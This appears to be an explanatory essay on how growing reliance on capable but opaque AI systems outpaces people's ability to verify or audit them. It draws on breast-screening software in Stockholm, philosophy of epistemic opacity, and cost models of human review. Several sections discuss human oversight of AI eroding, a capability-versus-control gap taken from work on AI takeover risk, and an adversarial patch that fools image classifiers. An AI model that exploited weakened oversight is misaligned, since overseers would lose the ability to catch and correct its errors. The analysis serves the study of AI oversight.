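# The opacity-dependency paradox: growing reliance on AI systems that cannot be verified or audited

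## The claim and the argument behind it

The opacity-dependency paradox is the claim that as artificial intelligence (AI) systems grow more capable, people gain more by relying on them but become less able to tell whether they are right. People then rely most on the systems they are least able to check, which are also the hardest to give up. The claim concerns ordinary institutions such as banks, employers, hospitals and courts, and does not assume that any system is malicious.

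Breast screening at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm shows how such a process could start. Two radiologists read every screening mammogram there until June 2023, when the hospital replaced one of them with a commercial AI system after a trial with 55,581 women. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that two radiologists found 250 cancers in the trial, one radiologist plus AI found 261, and AI alone found 246 while recalling about half as many women for further examination. Reading time has fallen by 36 percent since the change and a queue of five to six weeks has gone, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024).

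The hospital invites some 80,000 women a year and at least three quarters of them come, so the change removes roughly 60,000 radiologist readings a year. The remaining radiologist still reads without seeing the AI's result. But the department has now turned its attention to AI-only reading, and one of the trial's researchers thought AI could eventually take over most screening assessments (Karolinska Institutet, 2023).

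Suppose the vendor improves the software every year, and each time the hospital gives it a larger share of the scans. The hospital's doctors read fewer scans unaided, and new radiologists train on fewer still. After a decade, the department might have the best scan reader it has ever had and hardly anyone who can notice its mistakes. Nobody has reported such a decline at Sankt Göran. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a systematic review, records the worry that radiologists who leave normal mammograms to AI will lose their familiarity with normal images, but as a warning rather than a measured effect. The decline is therefore a projection, and the paradox is an argument about what would cause it.

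### Terms

Capability means how well a system performs a task, measured by its results. Reliance means acting on a system's output without redoing the work, as the Stockholm hospital Sankt Göran does when its staff accept the software's reading as one of the two that each mammogram needs. Reliance becomes dependence when people cannot end it without serious loss because no adequate alternative is ready. It is less clear that Sankt Göran depends on its system, since the radiologists who did the second readings until 2023 could presumably do them again, though this would mean returning to the evening and weekend shifts that led the hospital to look for help.

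Withdrawal means ending the use of a system by replacing it, suspending it or doing the work without AI. The exit cost is everything an institution loses or spends in withdrawing, including worse results during and after the change.

Verification means using evidence to establish that an output is correct or that a system meets a stated standard. A biopsy can verify a single reading, and the Stockholm trial verified the performance of one piece of software on one population. An audit is an examination of a system against a stated standard by someone independent of both its maker and its user, so a hospital that tests its own software is verifying it, not auditing it. A system is opaque when a person who needs to know how it reached an output cannot find out. Trade secrecy is one of several sources of opacity.

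Part of the opacity comes from how engineers build these systems. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (Wu, Li and Bouvry, 2023) describes machine learning as a reversal of rule-based programming, in which people write the rules and the machine applies them. A programmer might write a line that flags any cluster of bright specks above a certain size in a mammogram, and a doctor who doubts the result can find that line and dispute it. With a learned model, engineers supply examples, such as old mammograms with the later diagnoses attached, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs match the diagnoses well. Nobody wrote the numbers that make up the model, and someone with full access could read every one and still not know why the model flagged a particular image.

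### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Greater capability raises the value of relying on a system.
2. Greater capability makes the system harder to verify or audit.
3. Reliance wears away the skills, staff and records that people need to check the system or replace it.
4. Without those skills, staff and records, withdrawal costs more than continuing, even when trust in the system is not justified.

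The conclusion is that as an AI system becomes more capable, people rely on it more without being able to check it, and become less able to stop relying on it.

The easiest step to accept is that capability attracts reliance. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace...* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, told a panel in March 2026 that letting AI do the first reading of scans could bring "major savings" once state regulations allowed it. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, answered that AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. They disagree about how capable the software is, but neither disputes that hospitals would want to use it if it were capable enough.

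The premise about verification is more doubtful, and it has two versions. In the first, a better system is harder to check on the same task, perhaps because it is larger and more complicated inside. In the second, people give better systems harder tasks, which lack a quick test. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues for the second version. It holds that AI is most useful for ill-structured modelling, unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, where no bounded check exists and a person needs full competence in the subject to verify anything. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* raises a similar concern about the natural sciences, reporting that researchers increasingly use data sources and tools they often cannot inspect or verify.

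Mammography fits this premise rather badly. A tumour is either present or absent, biopsies and later scans eventually settle many cases, and a hospital can count hits and misses without knowing how the model works inside. But the Stockholm trial could compare AI with two radiologists because it had human readings to set beside the software's. A department that moves to AI-only reading stops producing those readings and loses its most direct way of learning whether next year's version is worse on some group of patients.

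The human readings are a good example of the "records" in the third premise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the loss of skills in 1983 as part of what she called the ironies of automation. As *Ascertaining Learning* summarises her account, a machine takes over the routine parts of a job and leaves the operator to monitor it and handle whatever it cannot do, but the skill that monitoring requires erodes with disuse. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) explain the loss of staff in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. People become experts through entry-level work, so firms that automate it save money now but have fewer people later who could check the machine. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop".

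The last premise adds a comparison of costs. An institution withdraws when it expects continuing to cost more than leaving. Each year, lost skills and missing staff raise the cost of leaving, while poor verification keeps the expected cost of continuing unclear. Decision-makers rarely give an unclear harm more weight than a known expense. Trust has little to do with this decision, and a manager who privately distrusts the system may still be right, on the available figures, to keep it for another year.

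### A trap made of incentives

"Paradox" here loosely means a trap in which people make choices that are each sensible at the time and end up in a position none of them would have picked. In logic, a paradox derives a contradiction from premises that all look true, but the four premises here can all be true together.

Catalini and colleagues give the fullest economic account of why reliance on AI outgrows people's ability to verify it. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and stored knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because verification takes human time and experience. This widens what they call the measurability gap, the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. When work is cheap to automate and affordable to verify, AI does what its buyers hope. When work is cheap to automate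 but too expensive to verify, firms deploy AI anyway. Catalini and colleagues call this decision "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on other people.

If that is correct, warning managers about the danger will not do much good, because they may already know about it. The paper instead proposes changing incentives through public investment in the means of verification and liability rules that make firms bear the rare large losses. Its argument rests on a model rather than measurements, and depends heavily on the assumption that verification stays tied to human speed. The three economists deny that the bad outcome is inevitable and expect a far better one if verification grows alongside the power of AI agents.

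That condition can be put more exactly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, study much larger dangers than a bad screening programme, but their notation carries over. They write the gap between capability and control at time *t* as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where the first term stands for what AI systems can consequentially do and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, evaluate, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens only while capability grows faster than control. Put the capacity to check in place of control, and the same inequality gives the condition on which the paradox depends. If checking improves as fast as capability, the second premise is false and the conclusion no longer follows. People might go on depending on AI, much as they depend on electricity, but they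 would have grounds for their trust and would find out if those grounds disappeared.

Sienicki and Sienicki attach two cautions that also apply here. First, neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand and cannot be used for calculation. Second, the direction of the gap does not determine whether an arrangement is safe. The margin may still be adequate as the gap widens, and an arrangement with a steady gap may have been unsafe from the start.

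### Related ideas under other names

"Opacity-dependency paradox" is not an established term. Most of the ideas behind it have appeared elsewhere under better-known names, and three of these are similar enough to be confused with it.

In *Rational Opacity*, published in May 2026, United Nations University rector Tshilidzi Marwala defines "rational opacity" as the condition in which the most consequential decisions in public life come from processes that nobody can fully explain, including the engineers who built them. He argues that the qualities that make AI valuable in governance also make it hard to govern, which amounts to the first two premises taken together. But his concern is legitimacy, and his concept does not explain why people cannot stop relying on these systems. A person whom a system refuses a loan or parole has no meaningful way to appeal if nobody can give a reason, and this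 would be just as wrong if the institution could drop the system tomorrow without losing anything.

Marwala also concedes that human institutions were always opaque and that AI replaces one form of opacity with another. This is a fair objection to any argument that compares AI with a perfectly transparent past. He replies that people can question and appeal a flawed human judgement, whereas a system that makes millions of decisions a day makes too many for the appeal procedures to handle. He would use AI to scrutinise AI, arguing that a system powerful enough to decide is powerful enough to examine decisions. Catalini and colleagues think this shortcut creates false confidence, because the checking system may share the blind spots of the system it checks. The disagreement matters because automated checking is the obvious way that oversight could keep pace with AI capability.

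The "oversight paradox" is nearer to the third premise. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, starts from the legal requirement that a human oversee high-risk AI. It argues that overseers stay competent through practice, but AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. Better AI can therefore weaken oversight. The article relies on benchmark scores and flight-simulator studies of automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without seeking or heeding contrary evidence), neither of which measures a loss of skill over time.

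The oversight paradox can arise without opacity. Even if a manual listed every rule a program follows, the people overseeing it could fall out of practice, though they could relearn the job from the manual. An opaque system has no such manual to relearn from, so opacity and lost skill are worse together than either is alone.

The oldest of the three is the dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs it from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know about the effects, and they must be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to say how. By the time they do, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, a government could easily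 have altered the car's design and use in 1908, but no one could foresee the air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, so many other things had developed around the car that changing it meant changing all of them.

Collingridge still saw some hope, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out in applying his dilemma to AI. He wanted people to favour decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list further strategies of his, including keeping several technical options open and managing how deeply a technology becomes embedded. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to pay for without some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. A hospital faces this problem when it decides how many scans its radiologists should go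 on reading without AI, because it must pay for the unaided reading as a kind of insurance without knowing the size of the risk.

The strongest form of the dilemma has held up poorly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of pollution control, civil aviation and nuclear power and finds that industrial democracies managed many of these risks successfully. Sometimes the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant. In other cases, engineers added layers of protection and learned from operating experience. Control often came late, but people did eventually gain the knowledge they needed for it.

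Opacity puts that last step in doubt. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes "epistemic opacity", in which even a system's developers do not reliably know its internal mechanisms or the long-term consequences of deploying it. Collingridge assumed that institutions would at least learn what they needed to know by waiting. With an opaque system, an institution may wait, become dependent, and still not know enough to act. This will not always happen, because some knowledge can come from results alone. For example, a hospital can learn that its software misses more tumours in dense breast tissue without learning why. But results take time to accumulate, and the UCLA article observes that operating experience teaches most about systems that stay the same, while significant changes leave operators ignorant again. A hospital that installs a better version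 every year must therefore collect much of its evidence again each time.

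## Not understanding a system and not being able to check it

A hospital can count the tumours its software misses without knowing why it misses them, so checking a system does not require understanding it. The opacity-dependency paradox arises only if people cannot check the systems they rely on. Arguments about "black boxes" often show only that people do not understand a system, so whether the paradox applies depends largely on how far people can check what they do not understand.

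### What makes a process opaque

Most philosophical work on the subject starts from a definition Humphreys (2009) gave for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. The person could often learn them, but the opacity is essential if human limits make it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought that scientific simulations were already essentially opaque, and Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that many AI systems are too.

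Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make "know" more precise by splitting it into access and surveyability. A person has access to a step if they can inspect it, and can survey a calculation if they can check all its steps in the time a human has. Someone who understands a processor's circuits can do both for a program that prints a short greeting. If the same person had every intermediate number in a climate simulation, they would have complete access but could not survey the calculation, because there are far too many numbers to check. Publishing all the numbers inside a large AI model similarly gives people access to them, but not a way to survey them.

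Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that these definitions are too narrow. Whether a scientist knows the steps of a process depends on how finely one divides it. A scientist can know the result for each simulated year, while it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Under this definition, a scientist who cannot check the additions can still reduce opacity by learning why the simulated sea level rises.

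It also matters who cannot understand the system. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, ties opacity to whether the person responsible for a decision can follow the steps in time. A driver who knows nothing about brakes loses little if a mechanic can trace the fault. But with a large language model, an AI system that produces text, neither the user nor the engineer can follow the steps as the model generates an output.

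### Where opacity comes from and what the law could remove

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, and *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) uses much the same division. Companies and public bodies may keep a system secret. The people who need to understand it may lack the technical training. Or a learned model may work in a way that does not match human reasoning. For example, a radiologist might look for a lump with a ragged edge, but a model may have no number that represents "ragged edge".

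Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that even someone with the expertise to understand a model may find that it has too many connections to examine, and that developers may retrain it before anyone has finished reviewing the old version.

Retraining can create what Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls update opacity, where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. Suppose a doctor uses software to diagnose a patient. After the vendor updates it, the software gives a different diagnosis for another patient who is the same in every relevant respect. The doctor cannot assume that the newer answer is better, because adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy, overall or for the worst-served group. Even training on the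 same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Two hospitals that update their copies separately can therefore get different diagnoses for such patients on the same day. Updates can also disrupt users' sense of when to rely on a system. Hatherley cites research in which this happened and the joint performance of people and machine fell sharply until the users adjusted.

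Courts and legislatures may be able to remove some of this opacity. In June 2026 the Oxford law professor Cofone argued in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that deliberate secrecy is the most consequential kind of opacity and that institutions choose it. His main example is nH Predict, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients on Medicare Advantage, a type of American health plan, would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists at STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the tool's predictions. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool went live. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on its internal AI review board, but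 did not order it to publish the source code.

According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The reversal rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate among all denials, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But it was reason enough to check a sample of the denials that nobody had appealed, which the company could have done without understanding the tool's internal calculations.

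Companies usually defend secrecy on two grounds. The first is that people would game a system they understood. Cofone answers that this defence holds only if people can easily change how they score on the disclosed criteria and doing so brings no real improvement. A borrower who starts paying bills on time to raise a credit score has become a better risk. The second ground is trade secrecy. Confidentiality agreements can often protect trade secrets while letting auditors see the code, regulators see the validation studies, and the public see error rates.

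So the law can remove secrecy. It can also give people without technical training access to experts, though they must then take an expert's word. No statute can make a large neural network's calculation match human reasoning, but a legislature can restrict where institutions use such networks, particularly where [a simpler model would do as well](#). The law can partly address update opacity. Regulators could require vendors to announce each update and report how the results changed, but users still would not know why they changed. Cofone's closing claim that opacity is "a governance problem" and not a fact about technology is therefore too strong, and he concedes that engineers often cannot say why a particular input produced a particular output. His case against secrecy does not depend on that claim, because denial and reversal rates are evidence about results.

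### Opaque systems that people can check, and clear ones that they cannot

Opacity and unverifiability can occur separately, as the following examples show.

| | People can score the results | Nobody can score the results |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the method | A bridge: engineers calculate the load it will bear, then test it | A scholarship fund's published points formula for finding the applicants who will "contribute most to society" |
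| Nobody can fully follow the method | Lithium: its mechanism is uncertain, but trials have shown that it stabilises mood | A language model that ranks the same applicants for the same quality |

Doctors have prescribed lithium for half a century without a settled account of how it works. They can do so responsibly because trials compare patients who take the drug with patients who do not, and that comparison is valid whatever the drug does in the brain. The scholarship formula is easy to understand, and any applicant can recompute a score by hand. But the fund cannot check whether the formula chooses well, because there is no agreed measure of contribution to society and the fund never learns what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. If the fund replaced the formula with a language model, applicants could no longer recompute their scores. Making the model fully transparent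 would restore that ability, but the fund would still be unable to check its choices.

A system's place in the table can differ between observers and change over time. UnitedHealth had the records needed to check nH Predict's accuracy, but patients did not. The mammography software at Sankt Göran belongs in the same category as lithium only as long as the hospital has other evidence to compare its results with.

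Understanding how a system works helps people check it, because it gives them a better idea of what to test. Vaassen cites evidence that people judge a system's reliability and fairness better when they understand the explanations for its outputs. But people can also accept a convincing explanation without testing it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

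### Whether tests can replace understanding

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to defend the use of opaque AI. According to Vaassen, London argued that patients, practitioners and researchers often do not fully understand how common treatments work, so demanding full transparency from AI would hold it to a higher standard than those treatments. London would restrict each system to the tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate.

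Durán and Formanek draw on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In their version, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computation produced it. Since nobody can follow all the steps, the evidence of reliability must come from outside the calculation, and they list four sources. Engineers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world, vary the assumptions to see whether the results hold, look at the record of successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge of the subject.

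*Beyond transparency* (2025), a later defence of the theory, applies it to an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals. The paper argues that if access to the algorithm's inner workings were enough for justification, it would justify believing the verdicts, even though outside evidence indicates that the algorithm is unreliable. The example usefully corrects the assumption that seeing how a system works settles whether to believe its output.

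Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well but thinks they leave out trust. Scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check, and according to a widely held view, they can do this responsibly only because they trust the colleagues who did it. This kind of trust applies only to people, because an instrument can fail but cannot betray anyone. An astronomer who uses a telescope without understanding it trusts the people who built it and do understand it. If an AI system is essentially opaque, no accountable person fully understands how it reaches its results, including any value judgements that affect them, so a scientist who relies on it does so blindly.

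This may ask too much of the people who take responsibility. In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) observes that parents answer for a three-year-old's behaviour without understanding the child's brain, and that scientists answer for their conclusions although much of their own thinking is hidden from them. He argues that developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He also worries that Koskinen's standard would excuse developers, because a company could cite its product's opacity as the reason nobody was fully responsible. The comparison with human minds has limits, however. Duede argues that although deep learning resembles both scientific instruments and human experts, what justifies belief in either cannot simply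 be carried over to it.

Ortmann answers Koskinen with an example from biology. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks, but does not reveal the principles behind its success. Laboratories can still check its predictions by determining structures experimentally. In the CASP contest, researchers predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can fit a model to the answers. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a protein researcher's account of the contest, reports that AlphaFold2 came close to experimental accuracy on most targets in 2020, and that the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. Ortmann concludes in *Of opaque oracles* that people can rely on an opaque system even if nobody they trust understands it, provided they have compelling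 empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context at hand and trustworthy researchers have done the testing properly.

That last requirement gives Koskinen part of what she wanted, because accountable people are still involved, though they now vouch for the test instead of the mechanism. AlphaFold2 is also an unusually favourable case, because independent laboratories had the answers before the predictions arrived. Even here, experiments have established roughly 300,000 structures, while AI has predicted more than 200 million. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that researchers largely take the predictions at face value in further modelling, for example in drug discovery, and that experiments come much later. Confidence in an untested prediction must depend partly on how closely the protein resembles those in the tests. Hospitals and courts seldom have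 anything like CASP, and if reliance reduces expertise, according to the paradox's third premise, they will also have fewer people able to run such a test.

### When a good record is not enough

A test supports a claim about cases like those in the test. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets out the standard method, in which developers measure a model's average error on data they already have and use it to estimate the error in practice. In symbols, they calculate

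$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for case $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the penalty for the difference between them. With enough cases that played no part in training, this comes close to the model's average error across the population that supplied them. If the model then meets a different population, the old figure gives no assurance about the new error unless someone knows how the two populations differ.

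Such changes can be mundane. Hatherley's examples include a hospital that replaces its records software, a neighbourhood that grows richer, and a celebrity's diagnosis that sends many more people to be tested for a rare condition. The way a model is used can change too. In one well-known case, a neural network trained on pneumonia records ranked people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct, because hospitals had sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept the asthma patients alive.

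Reliabilists can answer that the evidence never covered the new use. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving defeasible reasons, which further evidence can overturn, and ties them to the context in which the process runs. This is a sound account of when belief is justified, but it does not help a doctor notice that the context has changed. It also does not always settle what a doctor should do when the software disagrees. Hatherley points out that the software may be more reliable than doctors across a whole population but less reliable for the local community or for patients with a particular disease. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons.

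Rare failures pose a related problem because a system can do very well in ordinary tests that don't include the conditions under which it fails. Koskinen describes an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. Image classifiers labelled pictures containing the patch as a toaster, whatever else was in them. Ordinary photographs contain no such patch, so no amount of testing on them would have exposed the fault. Brown's team found it by deliberately attacking the classifiers, and a reliabilist can count the result of such an attack as evidence about robustness. But an attack reveals only the kinds of failure that somebody thinks to look for, and it is still not entirely clear why this one works.

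Some errors are also hard to recognise when they happen. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, discusses outputs that are wrong but superficially plausible, which a busy user has little reason to question. AI failures may be harder to investigate than mechanical ones. Schliesser compares language models with aircraft, whose recorders and wreckage let engineers trace a crash to its causes. Investigators may establish that a model's output contributed to an accident without being confident which instructions or internal states produced it, so they learn less about how to prevent another. High average accuracy may therefore not be enough to justify relying on a system where mistakes could do serious harm. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes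 contexts, even though such systems are often very accurate.

Better testing does not give a reason to someone who is owed one. Vaassen argues that an opaque algorithm can undermine the autonomy of the people it judges even if it is reliable, fair and open to challenge. A job applicant who learns that weak references led to a rejection can look for better ones, but one who learns only that the system is usually right has nothing to act on. Most applicants also lack the statistical training to assess that claim.

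Vaassen thinks people need much less than a survey of every step. On his account, a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor, while leaving the other causes alone, would change the outcome or its probability. People can understand what a volume knob does without understanding the circuit behind it, and a rejected applicant can likewise use a true statement that stronger references would have helped. The difficulty is making sure the statement is true. Koskinen notes that a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision, may not match the calculation that led to the decision. An employer could test the explanation by changing the references in the application and running the system again. But if the vendor updates the system while the applicant spends a year earning better references, the advice may no longer be true when the applicant reapplies.

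## Why better systems attract more reliance

The first premise of the paradox is that greater capability raises the value of relying on a system. Nobody has to be lazy or gullible for this to hold. A careful institution should rely on a system whenever the expected loss from its errors, plus the cost of checking its work, is lower than the expected loss of doing without it. For a single case, the rule is

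$$q(1-s)L + k < hL + w$$

where $q$ is the system's error rate, $s$ is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, $L$ is the loss from an uncaught error and $k$ is the cost of checking. On the right, $h$ is the error rate of people working unaided and $w$ is the extra cost of paying them to do the work. If nobody checks, $s$ and $k$ are zero.

A better system has a lower $q$, which strengthens the case for relying on it but weakens the case for checking it. Review is worthwhile only if $qsL > k$, meaning that the errors reviewers can expect to catch would cost more than the reviewers' time.

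### A worked example

Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases, and people working unaided get 10 percent of them wrong. Reviewing an AI system's answer takes five minutes per case, and reviewers catch half of the system's errors.

| | System errs in 5% of cases | System errs in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by people working unaided | 100 | 100 |
| Errors by the system, before review | 50 | 10 |
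| Errors avoided by relying on the system | 50 | 90 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 25 | 5 |
| Total review time | 5,000 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
| Review time per error caught | 200 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

If an uncaught error takes ten hours of staff time to correct, reviewing the weaker system is worthwhile, since 200 minutes of review saves 600 minutes of corrections. Reviewing the better system takes more time than it saves. The break-even point is one error in 60 cases. It would be hard to call a manager careless for stopping the reviews when the better system arrives, since this frees 83 hours of work and leaves the office with 10 uncaught errors instead of the 25 that reviewers used to miss.

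But the manager has to know that the error rate is 1 percent, and the reviews were how the office could measure it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how many cases someone must check without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below the break-even point. The number is roughly three divided by the break-even rate, or about 180 cases for a break-even rate of one error in 60. It doubles if reviewers miss half the errors. Even with reviewers who catch every error, a system that errs in 1 percent of cases would get through 180 cases without an error only about one time in six. The count also starts again whenever the vendor changes the system.

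Real reviewers can also choose how long to look. Lijo treats checking as a search in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs 600. The best checking time is then

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average search time, $c$ is the cost of a missed error and $R$ is the cost of a repair. Below the threshold $q^\dagger$, here about 0.85 percent, checking does not pay at all. When the system's error rate falls from 5 to 1 percent, the best checking time falls from about nine minutes a case to less than one. Yet 0.85 percent of cases still go out with an error, exactly as before. The whole improvement goes into saved time, and the finished work gets better only when the system is good enough that nobody should check it.

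Faster checking would change this. If the office could cut its review time from five minutes to one as the error rate fell from 5 to 1 percent, catching an error would still take 200 minutes and the reviews could continue. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, found that making a tool cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share of output that people had to review from 100 to 49 percent. That reduction is useful but far short of the fivefold cut this office needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

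A firm that wants its staff to keep checking must also give them a reason to. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

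In the office example, a five-minute review raises the chance that a case is right by 2.5 percentage points with the weaker system, so a bonus for each correct case must be worth at least 200 minutes' pay to justify the effort. With the better system, the review adds only half a percentage point, so the bonus must be worth at least 1,000 minutes' pay, and the firm would owe it on nearly every case. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm may give up on oversight, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

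### Price, volume and competition

The rule applies to one case at a time and leaves out the system's price, which has been falling very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a score and runs at about half that quarterly rate two years later. Estimates also vary widely with the method and the benchmark, and those cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

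Human attention has not become cheaper at anything like this rate, so review makes up a growing share of the cost of using AI. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. OpenAI advertised that leading models could do the work about 100 times faster than experts. But if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits GPT-5, a 2025 model, to a speedup of 3.6 times. A manager under pressure to cut costs can see that most of the remaining gain would come from skipping that review.

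More cases make full review harder still. If the office's caseload tripled, reviewing everything would take 250 hours instead of 83. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how each minute reviewers spend on one output delays every task waiting behind it, so as the queue grows, they check fewer outputs of the same apparent risk. Better accuracy may not make up for the extra volume. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications a review agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. By then the agency may also have no practical way to process the applications without machines.

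Firms also watch one another. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, include this kind of pressure in their equation for how the share of work that people delegate to AI, $D$, changes over time:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\delta \bar{D} + \gamma (K-H)\right]$$

$K$ is the AI's capability, $H$ is human capability, $\bar{D}$ is the average level of delegation among others, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the strength of the two influences. The $K - H$ term is negative when the AI is worse than people at the job, but the $\bar{D}$ term never is, so delegation grows even to a worse system if enough others delegate. Park and colleagues have social pressure in mind, but a firm that fears losing customers to a faster rival faces similar pressure. The equation is an assumption about how people behave, and their paper tests it mainly against data on lost skills, not data on why firms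 adopt AI.

A firm that adopts an AI system may reorganise work around it. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, use it for an average of 20 hours a week, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. A team that plans its deadlines and staffing around an agent writing the code has a reason to keep the agent besides the quality of its individual answers.

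### How many organisations use AI

Most organisations outside software have not gone nearly so far. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The rate was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. By sector, it was about 40 percent in information, 34 percent in finance and insurance, and 14 percent in retail. In November 2025 the Bureau changed its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in "any business function", so comparing these figures with earlier ones would exaggerate the growth.

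*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by employment, so that larger employers count for more, raises the figure to 32 percent. Surveys of workers give higher numbers, partly because people use AI that their employer has not formally adopted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports one survey in which about 41 percent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

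Growth in AI use looks steady rather than explosive. Between 20 and 23 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau they expected to use AI within six months. Such plans have been fairly accurate before. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI, and adoption had matched those plans by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026).

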